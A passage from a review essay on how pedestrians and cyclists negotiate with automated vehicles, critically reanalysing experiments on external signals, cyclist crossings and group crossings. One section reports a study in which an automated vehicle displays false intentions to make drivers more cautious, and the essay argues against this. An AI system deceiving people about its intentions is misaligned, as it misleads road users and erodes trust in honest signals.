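| First look until pedestrian starts to stop | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Own rating of attention to other traffic (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Trials in which the signal came on | none | all 32 | 17 of 32 |

With a yielding AV, the fixed signal shortened the encounter by 12.8% compared with no signal. The adaptive signal shortened it by a further 13.0%, for a total reduction of 24%. When Ye and colleagues presented the experiment as a demonstration of their platform, they wrongly gave 12.8% as the adaptive signal's gain with yielding AVs and 13.0% as its gain with non-yielding AVs.

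Sun and colleagues also report that the adaptive signal cut the number of prompts by 40% when the AV drove on, but their count of 17 prompts in 32 trials gives a reduction of 47%. When the AV yielded, the adaptive signal came on in every trial, so it could have helped only through its timing. The fixed signal came on before the AV began to brake. The researchers describe only one participant's record in detail. The fixed signal was on before this person first looked at the AV, and the person then watched the car for 3.75 seconds before crossing. With the adaptive signal, the same person set off a second after it came on.

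The evidence that the adaptive signal is better than the fixed one is weak. Sun and colleagues used independent-samples tests, which are probably too cautious for the reason given earlier. In these tests, the 1.1-second difference in encounter length was barely significant, and the difference in how soon people set off (4.8 against 5.4 seconds) was not significant. A better analysis might well confirm both differences. Either signal has a much clearer advantage over no signal.

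The safety results are mixed. When the AV drove on, people with the adaptive signal kept a larger average difference in arrival time from the human-driven car in the far lane than people with the fixed signal (3.25 against 2.86 seconds), which is consistent with their being less distracted. But their difference in arrival time from the AV was smaller, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the missing prompts. The program gives no prompt when it predicts that the pedestrian will wait, so if the prediction is wrong, the pedestrian gets no warning.

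### Signals that are not always true

An AV that adapts its signal to influence people could also display something false. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) asked whether a false signal could ever make an encounter safer, using the case of a human driver turning left across the path of an AV going straight.

In a game-theoretic model based on 484 real encounters, Liu and colleagues found that a false signal from the AV would have increased safety in 40 of them (8.3%). In 28 of the 40, the AV intended to go first but displayed a green arrow, meaning that it would yield. The driver, who was going to wait anyway, then expected the AV to take longer to clear the junction, so braked harder and left more room. In the other 12, the AV intended to yield but signalled that it would not, which made the driver hurry through sooner.

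The plan depends on predicting that the driver will wait despite the green arrow. If the driver trusts the arrow and turns, both vehicles will go at the same time. The plan looks far worse for pedestrians, because 19 people in the Leeds CAVE were caught on the road when a car signalled that it would yield and then drove on.

Liu and colleagues then tested 24 drivers in virtual reality. Each drove with no signal, with a signal that was always true, and with one that followed the model and could be false. Among the half who did not know that a signal could be false, the average post-encroachment time (PET) was 2.80 seconds with no signal, 3.27 with the true signal and 3.40 with the possibly false one.

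Allowing false signals improved average PET by 0.13 seconds, which is too small to mean much, particularly as the simulation updated only every half second. Liu and colleagues point to six of the 12 drivers, whose average PET rose from 2.92 to 3.59 seconds when the signal could be false. But these six were the drivers who had improved, so their average had to rise. The overall averages imply that average PET for the other six fell by about 0.4 seconds.

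The researchers warned 12 drivers that the signal might be false. These drivers rated their trust in it at about 5 out of 10, compared with about 8 for the others. With these drivers, both vehicles also took longer to get through the junction than with no signal, even when the signal was always true. The warned drivers did leave a larger PET with the true signal than the unwarned ones, so distrust made them more cautious as well as slower.

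Drivers who didn't know that the signal might be false hardly noticed, rating their trust at 8.1, compared with 8.3 when it was always true. But the public would eventually learn that AVs sometimes display false intentions, and honest signals would then lose much of their value too, which is a strong argument against false signals, even well-meant ones.

### Is movement enough?

Many researchers doubt that AVs need signals. In most of the studies that Zhanguzhinova and colleagues reviewed, researchers concluded that pedestrians still rely mainly on the vehicle's movement, and advised against signals that use text or give instructions. This fits both the roadside evidence that drivers rarely gesture and the Leeds failure trial, in which almost two-thirds of participants were not on the road when the car passed. Sun and colleagues found that people could tell fairly easily when an AV was not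 going to stop, which suggests that a "DON'T WALK" display is often unnecessary.

However, people in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment crossed sooner when the vehicle signalled with a light, even though it braked the same way without one. Even the group whose light came on a second after braking began crossed sooner. Without the light, people could still cross safely by judging the vehicle's movement, but they hesitated longer than they needed to.

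Whether the time saved justifies the risk depends on how often signals are wrong, which no laboratory experiment can measure. In Zou and colleagues' study, the yellow light saved 1.8 seconds at the kerb. If a pedestrian would wait a million seconds to avoid a crash, as in one version of the game of chicken earlier, then by a rough calculation, relying on the signal alone is worthwhile only if it leads to a crash less than about once in 560,000 crossings. Somebody who also checks that the car is slowing can accept a much less reliable signal, but saves less time.

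A simple signal may avoid part of this problem. Zhanguzhinova and colleagues describe an experiment in which more people felt safe crossing in front of a yielding car when it had brake lights on the front than when it had no signal. Wiring such a light directly to the brakes would prevent the failure in the Leeds CAVE, where the signal came on while the car continued at full speed. The light could still mislead a pedestrian if the AV were slowing for someone else, or if it braked briefly and then drove on.

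## How do cyclists negotiate with automated vehicles?

A pedestrian who doubts whether an AV will stop can wait on the kerb and lose a second or two, but a cyclist is already moving and has to decide while there is still room to brake. A pedestrian can stop within a step, whereas a cyclist riding at 15 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 7 metres. The cyclist therefore has to decide at least 1.7 seconds before reaching the AV's path.

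Stopping and starting again also takes more effort for a cyclist than for a pedestrian. A rider and bicycle weighing 90 kg together have about ten times as much kinetic energy at 15 km/h as a person walking, and regaining it after a stop takes roughly 8 seconds of pedalling at 100 watts. Balancing becomes harder as the bicycle slows, and a rider who stops has to put a foot down. Cyclists therefore have good reason to keep rolling and hope that a gap opens.

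A pedestrian at the kerb usually sees the front or side of an automated vehicle (AV), but a cyclist may be ahead of it, beside it or behind it. Al-Taie (2025), in *Overcoming critical interface design challenges for Automated Vehicle-cyclist interaction*, describes ten studies of how AVs could communicate with cyclists, and concludes that cyclists must be able to see a signal from anywhere around the vehicle and that it should show only whether the AV is yielding.

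Automated vehicles sometimes approach cyclists from behind. *Study on the Impact of eHMI* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites a controlled field test in which automated vehicles followed and overtook 29 cyclists. Overtaking was riskier than following, and some riders responded by speeding up or moving closer to the roadside.

When an AV turns at a side-street corner across the path of a cyclist going straight on, it has to slow down for the turn whether or not it will yield. Braking is therefore a much weaker sign of yielding than it is at a pedestrian crossing. A front brake light would have the same weakness, because it would come on in both cases.

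### Reading a turning vehicle

*Implicit communication in cyclist-vehicle interaction* (2024) tested which kind of braking cyclists prefer when an oncoming vehicle turns left across their path. In the study, 42 people at a bicycle set-up watched videos in which the vehicle braked early and steadily, braked later but harder, accelerated to clear the junction before the cyclist arrived, or drove in a way that would have caused a collision.

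Participants expected less risk, felt safer and were more willing to keep cycling when the vehicle braked early and steadily than when it braked late and hard. Early braking suits cyclists' need to decide early, because they may already have begun to slow down by the time a late-braking vehicle makes it clear that it will yield.

The accelerating vehicle broke the priority rule but left enough room. Participants expected more risk from it than from the late-braking vehicle, yet they felt no less safe and were just as willing to continue. This is a little worrying for designers, because an AV could learn that cyclists tolerate it taking their right-of-way. But the participants were watching a video, so they were in no danger if an accelerating vehicle misjudged the gap.

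### Right-of-way and the size of the gap

In *Cyclists' crossing intentions when interacting with automated vehicles* (2021), Nuñez Velasco, de Vries and colleagues at Delft measured how much priority matters to cyclists. They filmed a quiet rural crossing from a cyclist's viewpoint with a 360-degree camera, and 47 people, almost all of them daily cyclists, watched the videos in a headset that held a smartphone. Each video stopped when the vehicle was 0.5 or 2 seconds from the cyclist's path, and participants said whether they would keep going, speed up or slow down.

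The vehicle drove at 20 or 30 km/h. It was either an ordinary BMW or a Waymo car that the researchers had edited over the BMW, so both moved identically. The vehicle came from the right and had priority in half the videos, and in the rest it came from the left and the cyclist had priority. Each person saw all 16 combinations twice, which gave 1,500 usable answers.

The table shows how each condition multiplied the odds of slowing down or speeding up, compared with keeping the same speed.

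| Condition | Slow down | Speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 2.8 m away (0.5 s at 20 km/h) | × 10.6 | × 2.9 |
| Vehicle 4.2 m away (0.5 s at 30 km/h) | × 10.9 | × 1.4 (not significant) |
| Vehicle 11.1 m away (2 s at 20 km/h) | about the same | about the same |
| Vehicle 16.7 m away (2 s at 30 km/h) | reference | reference |
| Cyclist has priority | × 0.13 | × 0.37 |
| Ordinary car instead of AV | × 0.83 (not significant) | × 1.29 (not significant) |

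Nuñez Velasco and colleagues conclude that the vehicle's distance matters more than its speed, but time gap fits their results at least as well. People were just as likely to slow down for a vehicle 4.2 metres away as for one 2.8 metres away, and both vehicles were half a second from the crossing point. The same holds for the two longer distances.

Having priority divided cyclists' odds of slowing down by almost eight. By the method used earlier for the Leeds zebra crossing, that is equivalent to adding about 1.3 seconds to the time gap, compared with 2.7 seconds for the zebra crossing. The comparison is rough because the Leeds figure concerns who went first, and two time gaps are too few to show whether each extra second has the same effect. Priority also always changed with the side from which the vehicle approached, so some of its effect may be due to where the rider had to look.

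Unlike a cyclist on the road, a participant responding to a paused video has no bicycle to stop, so choosing to slow down takes no effort. The participant also chooses once, whereas a real cyclist can stop pedalling for a moment, see what the car does and then decide. Coasting like this is probably the most common way to negotiate on a bicycle, but the three answers don't distinguish it from stopping completely. The vehicle cannot respond either, so the experiment measures what people expect to do at the start of a negotiation.

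The headset also removed peripheral vision, so participants had to look towards the car to see it. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that this could delay when a rider notices a vehicle. Of the 47 participants, 28 felt safer than they would on a real road and 12 felt less safe.

### Does it matter that nobody is driving?

Participants in the Delft study intended to behave much the same in front of the AV as in front of the ordinary car. During the first 16 videos, only five people thought that any of the vehicles were automated. The researchers then told everyone which car was the AV and showed the videos again, but the type of vehicle still made no significant difference. The time gap had a stronger effect in the second session, but Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found that its effect had also grown between the two halves of the first session, so practice probably explains the increase.

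The average may hide differences between people. *A study on cyclists’ crossing behaviour when interacting with automated vehicles* (De Vries, 2019), the master's thesis behind the experiment, reports that participants who trusted AVs more than ordinary cars crossed in front of AVs more often, while those who trusted them less slowed down more. These differences were larger when participants knew which car was the AV. However, only six participants trusted AVs more, and the published model treats each person's 32 answers as independent, which can make a difference between small groups look more certain than it is.

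Nuñez Velasco and colleagues review earlier studies that used photographs and animations, which gave mixed results. One found no clear preference between automated and conventional vehicles, another found that people were slightly more confident that an AV would stop, and a third found that cyclists yielded more often to AVs. In the video study of turning vehicles, labelling a vehicle as automated had little influence, though participants were less certain about continuing when a vehicle that braked early was automated.

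On the road, many cyclists may not notice that the driver is missing. In *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2025), 37 people rode past a real car eight times on a closed route. In half the encounters, the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat. The car approached at about 10 km/h and stopped 1.5 metres from the cycle path.

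After the first four rides, 30% of the participants mentioned unprompted that the car had no driver. When the researchers asked them to look for a driver in the next four rides, they were right about whether there was one 93% of the time. They also looked at the car more often and for longer, even though they had a sign to read on the other side of the path. Berge and colleagues found that cyclists looked at the road in front of the car while it was far away and at the windscreen only once it was close. By then, a rider approaching a faster car may already have had to decide whether to brake.

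Cyclists may treat AVs differently once they know how the vehicles behave. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues cite research in which cyclists who shared roads with self-driving shuttle buses gave way to them less and overtook them more over time. This resembles the behavior of the pedestrians who learned to step in front of automated minibuses. A single laboratory session is too short to show such changes.

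### Signals for somebody on the move

In *The effect of eHMI design on cyclists' crossing behaviour* (van der Poel, 2025), another Delft study, 31 people rode a stationary bicycle through a virtual shared space while an AV approached from the right at 15 km/h. The AV either stopped for them or drove on. A display on its roof showed nothing, text ("CYCLE" or "NO CYCLE"), a symbol (a cyclist or a cross) or a coloured light (green or red).

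Riders first changed their speed about 1.07 seconds after the signal point when a yielding AV showed nothing, compared with about 0.62 seconds when it showed text or a green light. The symbol did not significantly change this time. None of the signals significantly changed whether the cyclist or the AV went first. Every signal improved ratings of safety, trust and clarity, and the symbol scored highest on all three.

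When the AV drove on with a red light, riders took about 7.7 seconds to cross, compared with 6.3 seconds with no signal, and turned their heads more. Van der Poel suggests that the red light may have been hard to interpret. The order of the trials is a simpler explanation. Every participant saw the 11 scenes in the same order, starting with the red light, when they were still getting used to the encounter. The green light came last, when they had the most practice, and 30 of the 31 riders went ahead of the AV. The benefit of the text is better supported, because riders reacted faster to it in the fifth scene than to an AV without a signal in the tenth, despite having had less practice.

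Another problem is that a slow cyclist could have gone second without having to slow down or wait. The AV set off 35 metres from the point where their paths met, when the cyclist was 58 metres from it. If both travelled at 15 km/h, the AV would reach that point in 8.4 seconds and the cyclist in 13.9. The cyclist would have to average about 25 km/h to arrive at the same time as the AV. Riders took longer to cross when the AV drove on, though, so many of them probably did have to wait.

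The display faced forwards and to both sides, so a cyclist could see it when the AV came from the right. At the side-street corner, a cyclist coming up behind the turning AV would see its rear, which had no display.

The AV in this experiment followed a rule, so only the rider was negotiating. Mohammadi, Bruneau and Dozza (2026) studied the driver's side in *Modeling vehicle-cyclists' interactions to support automated driving and advanced driving assistance systems*, using a simulator with eye tracking to examine when drivers yield to a cyclist at a junction without traffic lights. They looked at how well drivers could see into the junction and how far apart in time the car and the bicycle would arrive. An AV could use a model of this behavior to yield when a cyclist would expect a human driver to.

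### One light for three kinds of road user

Designers would prefer a single signal for everyone, since separate messages for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers could confuse all three. Colley and colleagues tested one such signal, the pulsing cyan band, with 40 people who each took all three roles in turn. The participants were 21 to 30 years old and mostly students. Each experienced every role with and without the band, under three levels of distraction, for a total of 18 short scenes.

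The plainest version had nothing to distract the participant, the second had people standing nearby as visual clutter, and in the third somebody crossed the participant's own path. The scenes differed in more than the role.

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | cross a two-lane road | ride straight on past a side street | turn left at a crossroads |
| AV | stops in the near lane | is turning right across the cycle path | faces the driver, also turning left |
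| Priority | none mentioned | cyclist's | deadlock, according to the researchers |
| Who crosses the participant's path | a cyclist | pedestrians | cyclists |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.23 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| Time before entering, no light | no significant change | 18.84 s | 15.05 s |
| Time before entering, with light | no significant change | 20.24 s | 13.79 s |

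Besides raising average safety and trust ratings, as described earlier, the light made the AV's behaviour easier to understand (3.11 to 3.93 out of 5). Cyclists gave the lowest safety ratings and reported more mental effort than pedestrians. Colley and colleagues attribute this partly to cyclists' speed and longer braking distance, and partly to the simulator, whose bicycle brakes responded slowly. Slow brakes would give a rider good reason to feel unsafe near a turning car, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of speed and braking distance.

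The timing of the light may explain why drivers entered the junction sooner with it, while cyclists entered later. The strip began to blink only when the AV had stopped completely, and participants complained that this was late. Before each scene with the light, they had read that the strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". A cyclist who believed this would take an unlit strip to mean that the AV was not yet going to yield, and would hold back even while it was braking. Without the light, the same cyclist would have judged the braking. Drivers were already waiting in a standoff, so a late signal was still useful to them.

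Colley and colleagues wanted to test whether people understand the light intuitively. They write that they did not explain it, but the sentence about blinking in that text explains it quite clearly.

The lack of an effect on pedestrians is hard to interpret. The first AV to arrive after 18 seconds yielded, but pedestrians entered the road after about 14 seconds on average when nobody crossed their path. The scenes lasted about 28 seconds with little variation, so some people may have stepped off the kerb early and waited in the road. If so, the moment of entry doesn't show when they decided to cross in front of the AV, and the light could have helped them without changing when they entered the road.

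The light's effect on gaze also differed by role. When pedestrians were crossing the cyclist's path, cyclists first looked at the AV after about 7.0 seconds without the light and 3.6 seconds with it. In the other cyclist scenes, the light made almost no difference. With the light, drivers first looked about 2.3 seconds earlier when there was no distraction, but 0.9 seconds later when cyclists crossed in front of them. These figures are rough because they are sums of several estimates from one statistical model. Participants also knew in advance which scenes would have a display, so early looks may be due more to the instructions than to the light.

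Colley and colleagues found that young adults in all three roles felt better about a yielding AV when it had this light, but that doesn't establish their conclusion that road users do not need different signals. They compared the light only with no light, so the experiment can't show whether a signal designed for cyclists would do better. The lack of a significant difference between roles is weak evidence of equal benefit, and usability ratings did depend on the combination of role, distraction and light. Since the roles also came with different priorities, traffic and equipment, differences between their scenes could have cancelled out a real difference between cyclists and pedestrians.

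The AV also yielded in all 18 scenes, so cyclists never had to recognise that an unlit band meant it was about to turn across their path. At a corner, that is the more important message. An AV slows down whether it is about to yield or turn, so a cyclist who misses the band or sees it too late has few other cues to tell which it will do. A fair test would have the same AV sometimes turn without waiting, and cyclists, pedestrians and drivers would all meet it under the same priority rule.

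To fix the late signal, Colley and colleagues recommend that future designs light up when the AV is still 3 to 5 seconds away. A cyclist at 15 km/h, who has to decide at least 1.7 seconds before reaching the AV's path, could then use it. But the cyclist would have to rely on the light before the AV's braking confirms it, as pedestrians in the Leeds CAVE did when the light came on and the car drove through. A cyclist who has kept pedalling can only brake or swerve, and can't step back onto the kerb as those pedestrians could.

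## What changes when several people cross at once?

Suppose the AV turning at the side-street corner stops for the cyclist. The pedestrian at the kerb sees the stationary car, mistakenly thinks it is yielding to them, and starts to walk. Once the cyclist has passed, the AV sets off again, because its software did not detect that the pedestrian wanted to cross.

This mistake can happen only when there is more than one person in the scene. One person stepping out may also lead another to follow, and somebody standing at the kerb can hide the car from the person behind them.

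### Whom is the AV yielding to?

Researchers have studied the question of whom an AV's message addresses more than any other problem that comes with larger numbers of road users. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that 30 studies, more than half of those it reviewed, dealt with it. In one of them, by Hübner and colleagues, an AV met a pedestrian and the driver of an ordinary car at the same time. When the AV signalled that the other person could go, most participants mistakenly thought the signal was for them.

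*Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator*, by Tran, Parker and colleagues, used the scene mentioned earlier, in which two live pedestrians, strangers to each other, stand 10 metres apart and an AV might stop for either of them. Participants crossed with no signal and with signals on the AV, in the surrounding street and on the pedestrians themselves.

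The AV's movement alone gives the nearer pedestrian little indication of whom it is yielding to. According to Tran and Parker, the AV approached at 50 km/h and braked at 2.4 m/s², starting 40 metres from the pedestrian it was yielding to. If that was the farther pedestrian, the AV was only 30 metres from the nearer one when it started to brake, and it would pass that person 2.9 seconds later at about 25 km/h. To tell that the AV was not braking for them, the nearer pedestrian had to notice that it had started 0.7 seconds later than it would have if it were yielding to them.

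The AV's choices confused most participants. One asked, "Why did the vehicle stop for someone else and not for me?" Its stops were scripted in advance, with no rule for participants to discover. A real AV would usually stop for reasons people could learn, so the study probably overstates the confusion.

When there are several vehicles, the pedestrian also has to work out which are yielding. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares AVs that coordinate their signals, so that the pedestrian receives one message about the whole road, with AVs that each signal independently. A joint message could prevent the errors people make when they combine signals from two lanes, but it cannot cover human-driven cars, which were part of the traffic in this experiment. Two of the 32 participants told Tran and Parker that they had hardly considered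 turning back once they had started to cross, so a misleading message might be hard to correct.

### A pedestrian and a cyclist in front of one AV

Xu's Delft thesis is the closest published match to the side-street corner, because a live pedestrian and a live cyclist encountered an AV in the same scene. The virtual street was based on a shared space near the New Church in Delft. Forty people took part in pairs, some with a friend or colleague and the rest with a stranger.

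Two of the ten scenarios had a lone pedestrian, two had a lone cyclist, two had a pair of pedestrians, and four had a pedestrian with a cyclist. Participants started either on the side nearer to the AV or 3 metres farther away. The AV always came from the right, braked early and gave way.

The table adds up the estimates in Xu's statistical models for each situation. Negotiation time starts at the button press. The cyclists' gaze recordings were too few to analyse.

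| Participant | Start | Negotiation time | Distance to AV when setting off | Time looking at AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian alone | farther | 8.2 s | 13.3 m | 2.6 s |
| Pedestrian alone | nearer | 6.0 s | 15.0 m | 2.1 s |
| Pedestrian with pedestrian | farther | 6.5 s | 16.4 m | 1.5 s |
| Pedestrian with pedestrian | nearer | 6.7 s | 13.8 m | 1.7 s |
| Pedestrian with cyclist | farther | 5.4 s | 16.6 m | 1.4 s |
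| Pedestrian with cyclist | nearer | 6.0 s | 15.3 m | 1.1 s |
| Cyclist alone | farther | 2.1 s | 14.7 m | – |
| Cyclist alone | nearer | 2.1 s | 13.1 m | – |
| Cyclist with pedestrian | farther | 2.1 s | 19.7 m | – |
| Cyclist with pedestrian | nearer | 2.1 s | 19.0 m | – |

Pedestrians who started farther from the AV set off 1.6 seconds sooner when crossing with another pedestrian, and 2.8 seconds sooner with a cyclist, than when crossing alone. Those who started nearer did not set off any sooner with company. Pedestrians also looked at the AV for 0.5 to 1.2 seconds less when they crossed with someone else. Two pedestrians crossing together waited almost equally long, whereas the waiting times of pedestrians crossing alone differed by 2.2 seconds between the two starting positions. Xu takes this as a sign that the pair coordinated without speaking.

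The comparison depends heavily on the 8.2-second wait for a lone pedestrian starting farther away, since pedestrians in the other five situations waited between 5.4 and 6.7 seconds. Xu did not randomise the order within each group of scenarios, and this situation is listed first. If participants followed the listed order, it was their first crossing on foot in the virtual street. Xu acknowledges that people may have walked unusually slowly in this situation because they were still getting used to virtual reality. They may also have hesitated longer for the same reason.

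Practice could explain part of the effect of crossing with someone else, as well as the difference between crossing with a pedestrian and with a cyclist. Averaged over the two starting positions, negotiation time fell from 7.1 seconds alone to 6.6 with a pedestrian and 5.7 with a cyclist. Time looking at the AV fell from 2.4 seconds alone to 1.6 with a pedestrian and 1.3 with a cyclist. The thesis lists the three groups of scenarios in the same order, so the experiment cannot show that a cyclist affects a pedestrian more than another pedestrian does.

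### Why cyclists barely reacted to company

Cyclists waited about two seconds whether or not somebody was beside them. Xu suggests that cyclists feel less like part of a group than pedestrians do, and cites research in which cyclists preferred to weave around pedestrians.

A simpler explanation is that the cyclists hardly needed the AV to yield. A lone cyclist starting farther away set off when the AV was 14.7 metres away, or 3.5 seconds at its approach speed of 15 km/h. Crossing took 2.2 seconds, so the cyclist would have been across before the AV arrived even if it had never braked. Pedestrians took about 6.5 seconds to reach the other side and depended on the AV slowing down, so they had more reason to notice what a companion was doing.

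Cyclists set off with the AV 5 to 6 metres farther away when a pedestrian was with them, and Xu concludes that company prompts earlier decisions. But their negotiation time did not change. If the AV's timing had been the same in every trial, it would also have been at the same distance when they set off. Apparently, either the AV ran more than a second later in the shared trials, relative to the button press, or one of the two measures is wrong. The thesis also prints the same goodness-of-fit figures for both measures, which suggests a copying error.

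If the AV was running late in the shared trials, it would also have given the pedestrians more room to cross at any given moment, whether or not the presence of others made them bolder.

Crossing with others also changed where pedestrians walked. They drifted towards the middle of the shared space when alone, but less so with another pedestrian. Pedestrians on the AV's side of a cyclist moved away from the cyclist, which apparently took them slightly closer to the AV. The cyclists had no steering, so they could not make room.

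### Did people trust the AV more in company?

Xu writes in the summary that participants reported more trust in the AV when they crossed with somebody else, but the experiment did not measure this, because each person rated trust only once, after all ten scenarios. The average was 5.0 out of 7, which Xu compared with 4.4 in an earlier Delft experiment. That experiment had different participants, a different street and partly different AV behaviour, and people in it also crossed both alone and in pairs.

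Participants separately rated how safe they had felt as pedestrians on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.35 alone, 5.60 with a cyclist and 5.75 with another pedestrian. This suggests they felt safer in company, but the differences are small, and Xu reports no statistical test of them.

### An earlier Delft study with the opposite result

In the earlier experiment, *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), 50 people aged 17 to 76 completed both solo and paired scenes. In the paired scenes, two live pedestrians started 4 metres apart in a virtual copy of a shared space in Amsterdam. The AV drove straight or turned at a T-junction. It showed no signal, a green pedestrian sign on its windscreen or a green zebra crossing projected onto the road.

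The pedestrian farther from the AV took longer to set off when crossing with someone else. The delay was about 0.21 seconds for every metre between the two people when they decided to cross, or about 0.8 seconds at 4 metres. Xu later found that the farther pedestrian set off sooner.

In both experiments, the farther pedestrian looked at the AV less when another pedestrian was present. Feng and colleagues suggest that the other person's sudden appearance distracted them. But before deciding, the farther pedestrians looked at the other person for only 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 seconds for the nearer ones. Looking away for 0.18 seconds is too short to account for a delay of 0.8 seconds, although people can notice somebody without looking straight at them.

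Xu attributes the difference in timing to the earlier head-and-shoulders avatars, which may have distracted people and made a companion's intentions harder to read. That is possible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the solo baseline. Unfamiliarity may have affected Xu's first solo scene more than any of the 12 in Feng and colleagues' experiment, because they randomised the order.

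The instructions may matter even more. Feng and colleagues asked people to cross at the last moment they felt safe, whereas Xu's thesis describes no such instruction. People who feel safer will wait longer if they follow that instruction, but will probably leave sooner without it. Both results could then mean that crossing with someone else makes the pedestrian farther from the AV bolder. This reading fits an experiment with ordinary traffic, cited by Feng and colleagues, in which the farther person in a pair entered the road with a narrower margin.

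Neither signal significantly changed how soon people set off. The signals came on only when the AV was 5.6 metres from the nearest pedestrian and had already slowed to 10 or 5 km/h, so they added little to what its movement showed. Both Delft experiments also kept the two people close enough together for one signal to apply to both, so neither experiment could test whether pedestrians misunderstand whom an AV's signal is meant for.

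### A companion who never moves

Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *You'll Never Walk Alone*, had 50 people stand at a virtual kerb near a life-sized figure that never moved. The figure was 2 to 10 metres away, either between the participant and the approaching AV or behind the participant. The AV came at 50 km/h and either drove past or stopped 3 metres short of whoever it would reach first. In half the trials it had a cyan light bar that glowed steadily until the AV began to brake, then switched to a moving pattern.

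Instead of walking, participants squeezed a trigger whenever they felt it would be unsafe to start crossing, and the pressure gave a score from 0 to 100. The average was 37.7 when the AV drove on and 27.0 when it yielded. The light bar lowered the average from 34.2 to 30.6, mostly by making yielding AVs feel safer. The distance to the figure hardly affected the score, which averaged 32.3 at 2 metres and 31.8 at 10 metres.

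Participants nevertheless said that the figure had influenced them. They rated the influence of its behaviour at 34 out of 100 when they could see it, even though it only stood still, and at 9 when it stood behind them. Alam and colleagues conclude that people overstate the influence of others when asked afterwards.

Spacing could also have had little effect in this experiment. A participant who stood second in line saw the AV stop 5 to 13 metres away, before it reached either pedestrian, so whom it had stopped for made no difference to the participant's safety, at least until it moved off again. In Tran and Parker's scene, by contrast, an AV yielding to the farther person drove past the nearer one. This experiment's layout may also explain why yielding AVs felt slightly safer when the figure was visible (25.6 against 28.4), since the AV then stopped farther from the participant.

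The companion could also block the participant's view. A figure half a metre wide and 2 metres away covers about 7 degrees on either side of the line along the kerb. When the AV began to brake, it was 45 metres from the participant and only 2 to 4 degrees from that line, so the figure would have hidden it completely. A figure 10 metres away would have covered less than 2 degrees on either side, leaving part of the car in view. Participants may have leaned to one side to see past the figure. The headset recorded head position, but Alam and colleagues report only which way the head turned.

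Asked how to improve the experiment, 26 of the 40 people who made suggestions wanted a companion who did more.

### Does one person's step license another's?

Xu reviews research on real streets which found that people standing next to a pedestrian who starts to cross tend to go before others who are waiting. It also found that some people set off and then turned back, especially in groups.

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, tested whether others can also hold people back. They assume that somebody steps out in front of traffic when

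value of stepping out − chance of punishment × penalty > value of waiting + chance of approval × reward

When an AV stops for everyone, there is no crash risk to deter people from stepping out, so only social penalties and rewards can keep them on the kerb.

In a virtual reality game, 36 people delivered pizza across a street with no marked crossing. Traffic came in two waves about 3 seconds apart, and participants could cross between them or wait for the second wave to pass. The first vehicle in the second wave was either an AV, which always stopped for anyone in the road, or a human-driven car, which stopped half the time if the participant gestured to it.

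Participants went in 71.4% of trials with an AV and 57.4% of trials with a human driver. Şahin and colleagues found that most of this difference came from the lower risk of a crash rather than from automation itself. Practice trials had shown participants that the AV would stop, so the experiment measured how they acted on that knowledge.

The scripted companion was a mother and child who waited, a walker who stepped out and made the cars stop, or a police officer, and a fourth condition had no companion. Şahin and colleagues report that social control reduced risky crossing in front of both kinds of vehicle, and that signs of formal enforcement had the strongest effect.

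The scoring rules may account for some of the officer's influence. In urgent trials, a participant earned two points for going in the gap and one for waiting. The officer caught people in half of the trials in which he appeared, and anyone he caught got nothing. With the officer present, going in front of an AV was therefore worth one point on average, the same as waiting. A participant who cared only about points would have had no reason to prefer going, whatever they thought of the law.

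A participant may follow the walker because the walker has broken the norm, or because the walker has already made the cars stop and following is now safe. To separate these two influences, an experiment would need a walker who steps out in front of a car that has not yet slowed.

If people do follow because the car has already stopped, an AV that never pushes in could wait a long time. Suppose that people arrive at random, everyone takes T seconds to cross, and anyone who arrives while somebody is still crossing follows at once. If the average interval between arrivals is a seconds, the AV's average wait from the first step is

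a × (e^(T/a) − 1)

If each person takes 4 seconds to cross, the AV waits about 6 seconds when someone arrives every 5 seconds on average, 13 seconds when someone arrives every 2 seconds, and 54 seconds when someone arrives every second. The Freezing Robot Problem therefore gets much worse in a crowd, even if nobody is trying to take advantage of the AV.

### Live and scripted companions compared

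The results differ on how much a companion matters. In both Delft experiments, a live companion changed when pedestrians set off, though in opposite directions. Alam and colleagues' motionless figure barely changed how safe people felt. Şahin and colleagues' scripted characters did change whether people crossed, probably because each gave the participant a reason to act, such as a penalty or a row of stopped cars. A companion's actions may therefore matter more than whether a person or a program controls them.

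Some evidence suggests that having a real person control the other pedestrian matters in itself. Xu cites a virtual reality experiment in which people crossed differently beside a live person than beside a computer-controlled one. Eight of Tran and Parker's participants said that having another real person there made the scene more authentic, and some waved to each other. But 14 found the other avatar's movements unnatural. Some onlookers felt nothing or were amused when virtual collisions happened, so a live companion did not necessarily make the danger feel real.

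### An AV that may refuse

Most recent experiments have tested one participant at a time. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* lists as a limitation that its participants crossed alone. In the experiment by Colley and colleagues, programs controlled everyone except the participant. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) deals with views blocked by vehicles, and its participants crossed with a hand-held controller.

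No published experiment appears to have had a live pedestrian, cyclist and driver compete for priority with an AV that may not yield. Rebling and colleagues and the Villanova team have both built platforms that support all three human roles, so the equipment for such an experiment exists.

If the pedestrian's and the cyclist's paths crossed, which they did not in the Delft study, one of them might brake for the other, and the AV might then go first. If the AV sometimes did not yield, researchers could also see whether people check the car for themselves or rely on a companion who has misjudged it.

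Such an experiment would need many participants. If 20 groups each met three refusals, there would be 60 refusals in all. If somebody followed a companion's mistaken step in one out of ten, that would give only six cases, too few to tell whether pedestrians or cyclists are more likely to follow.

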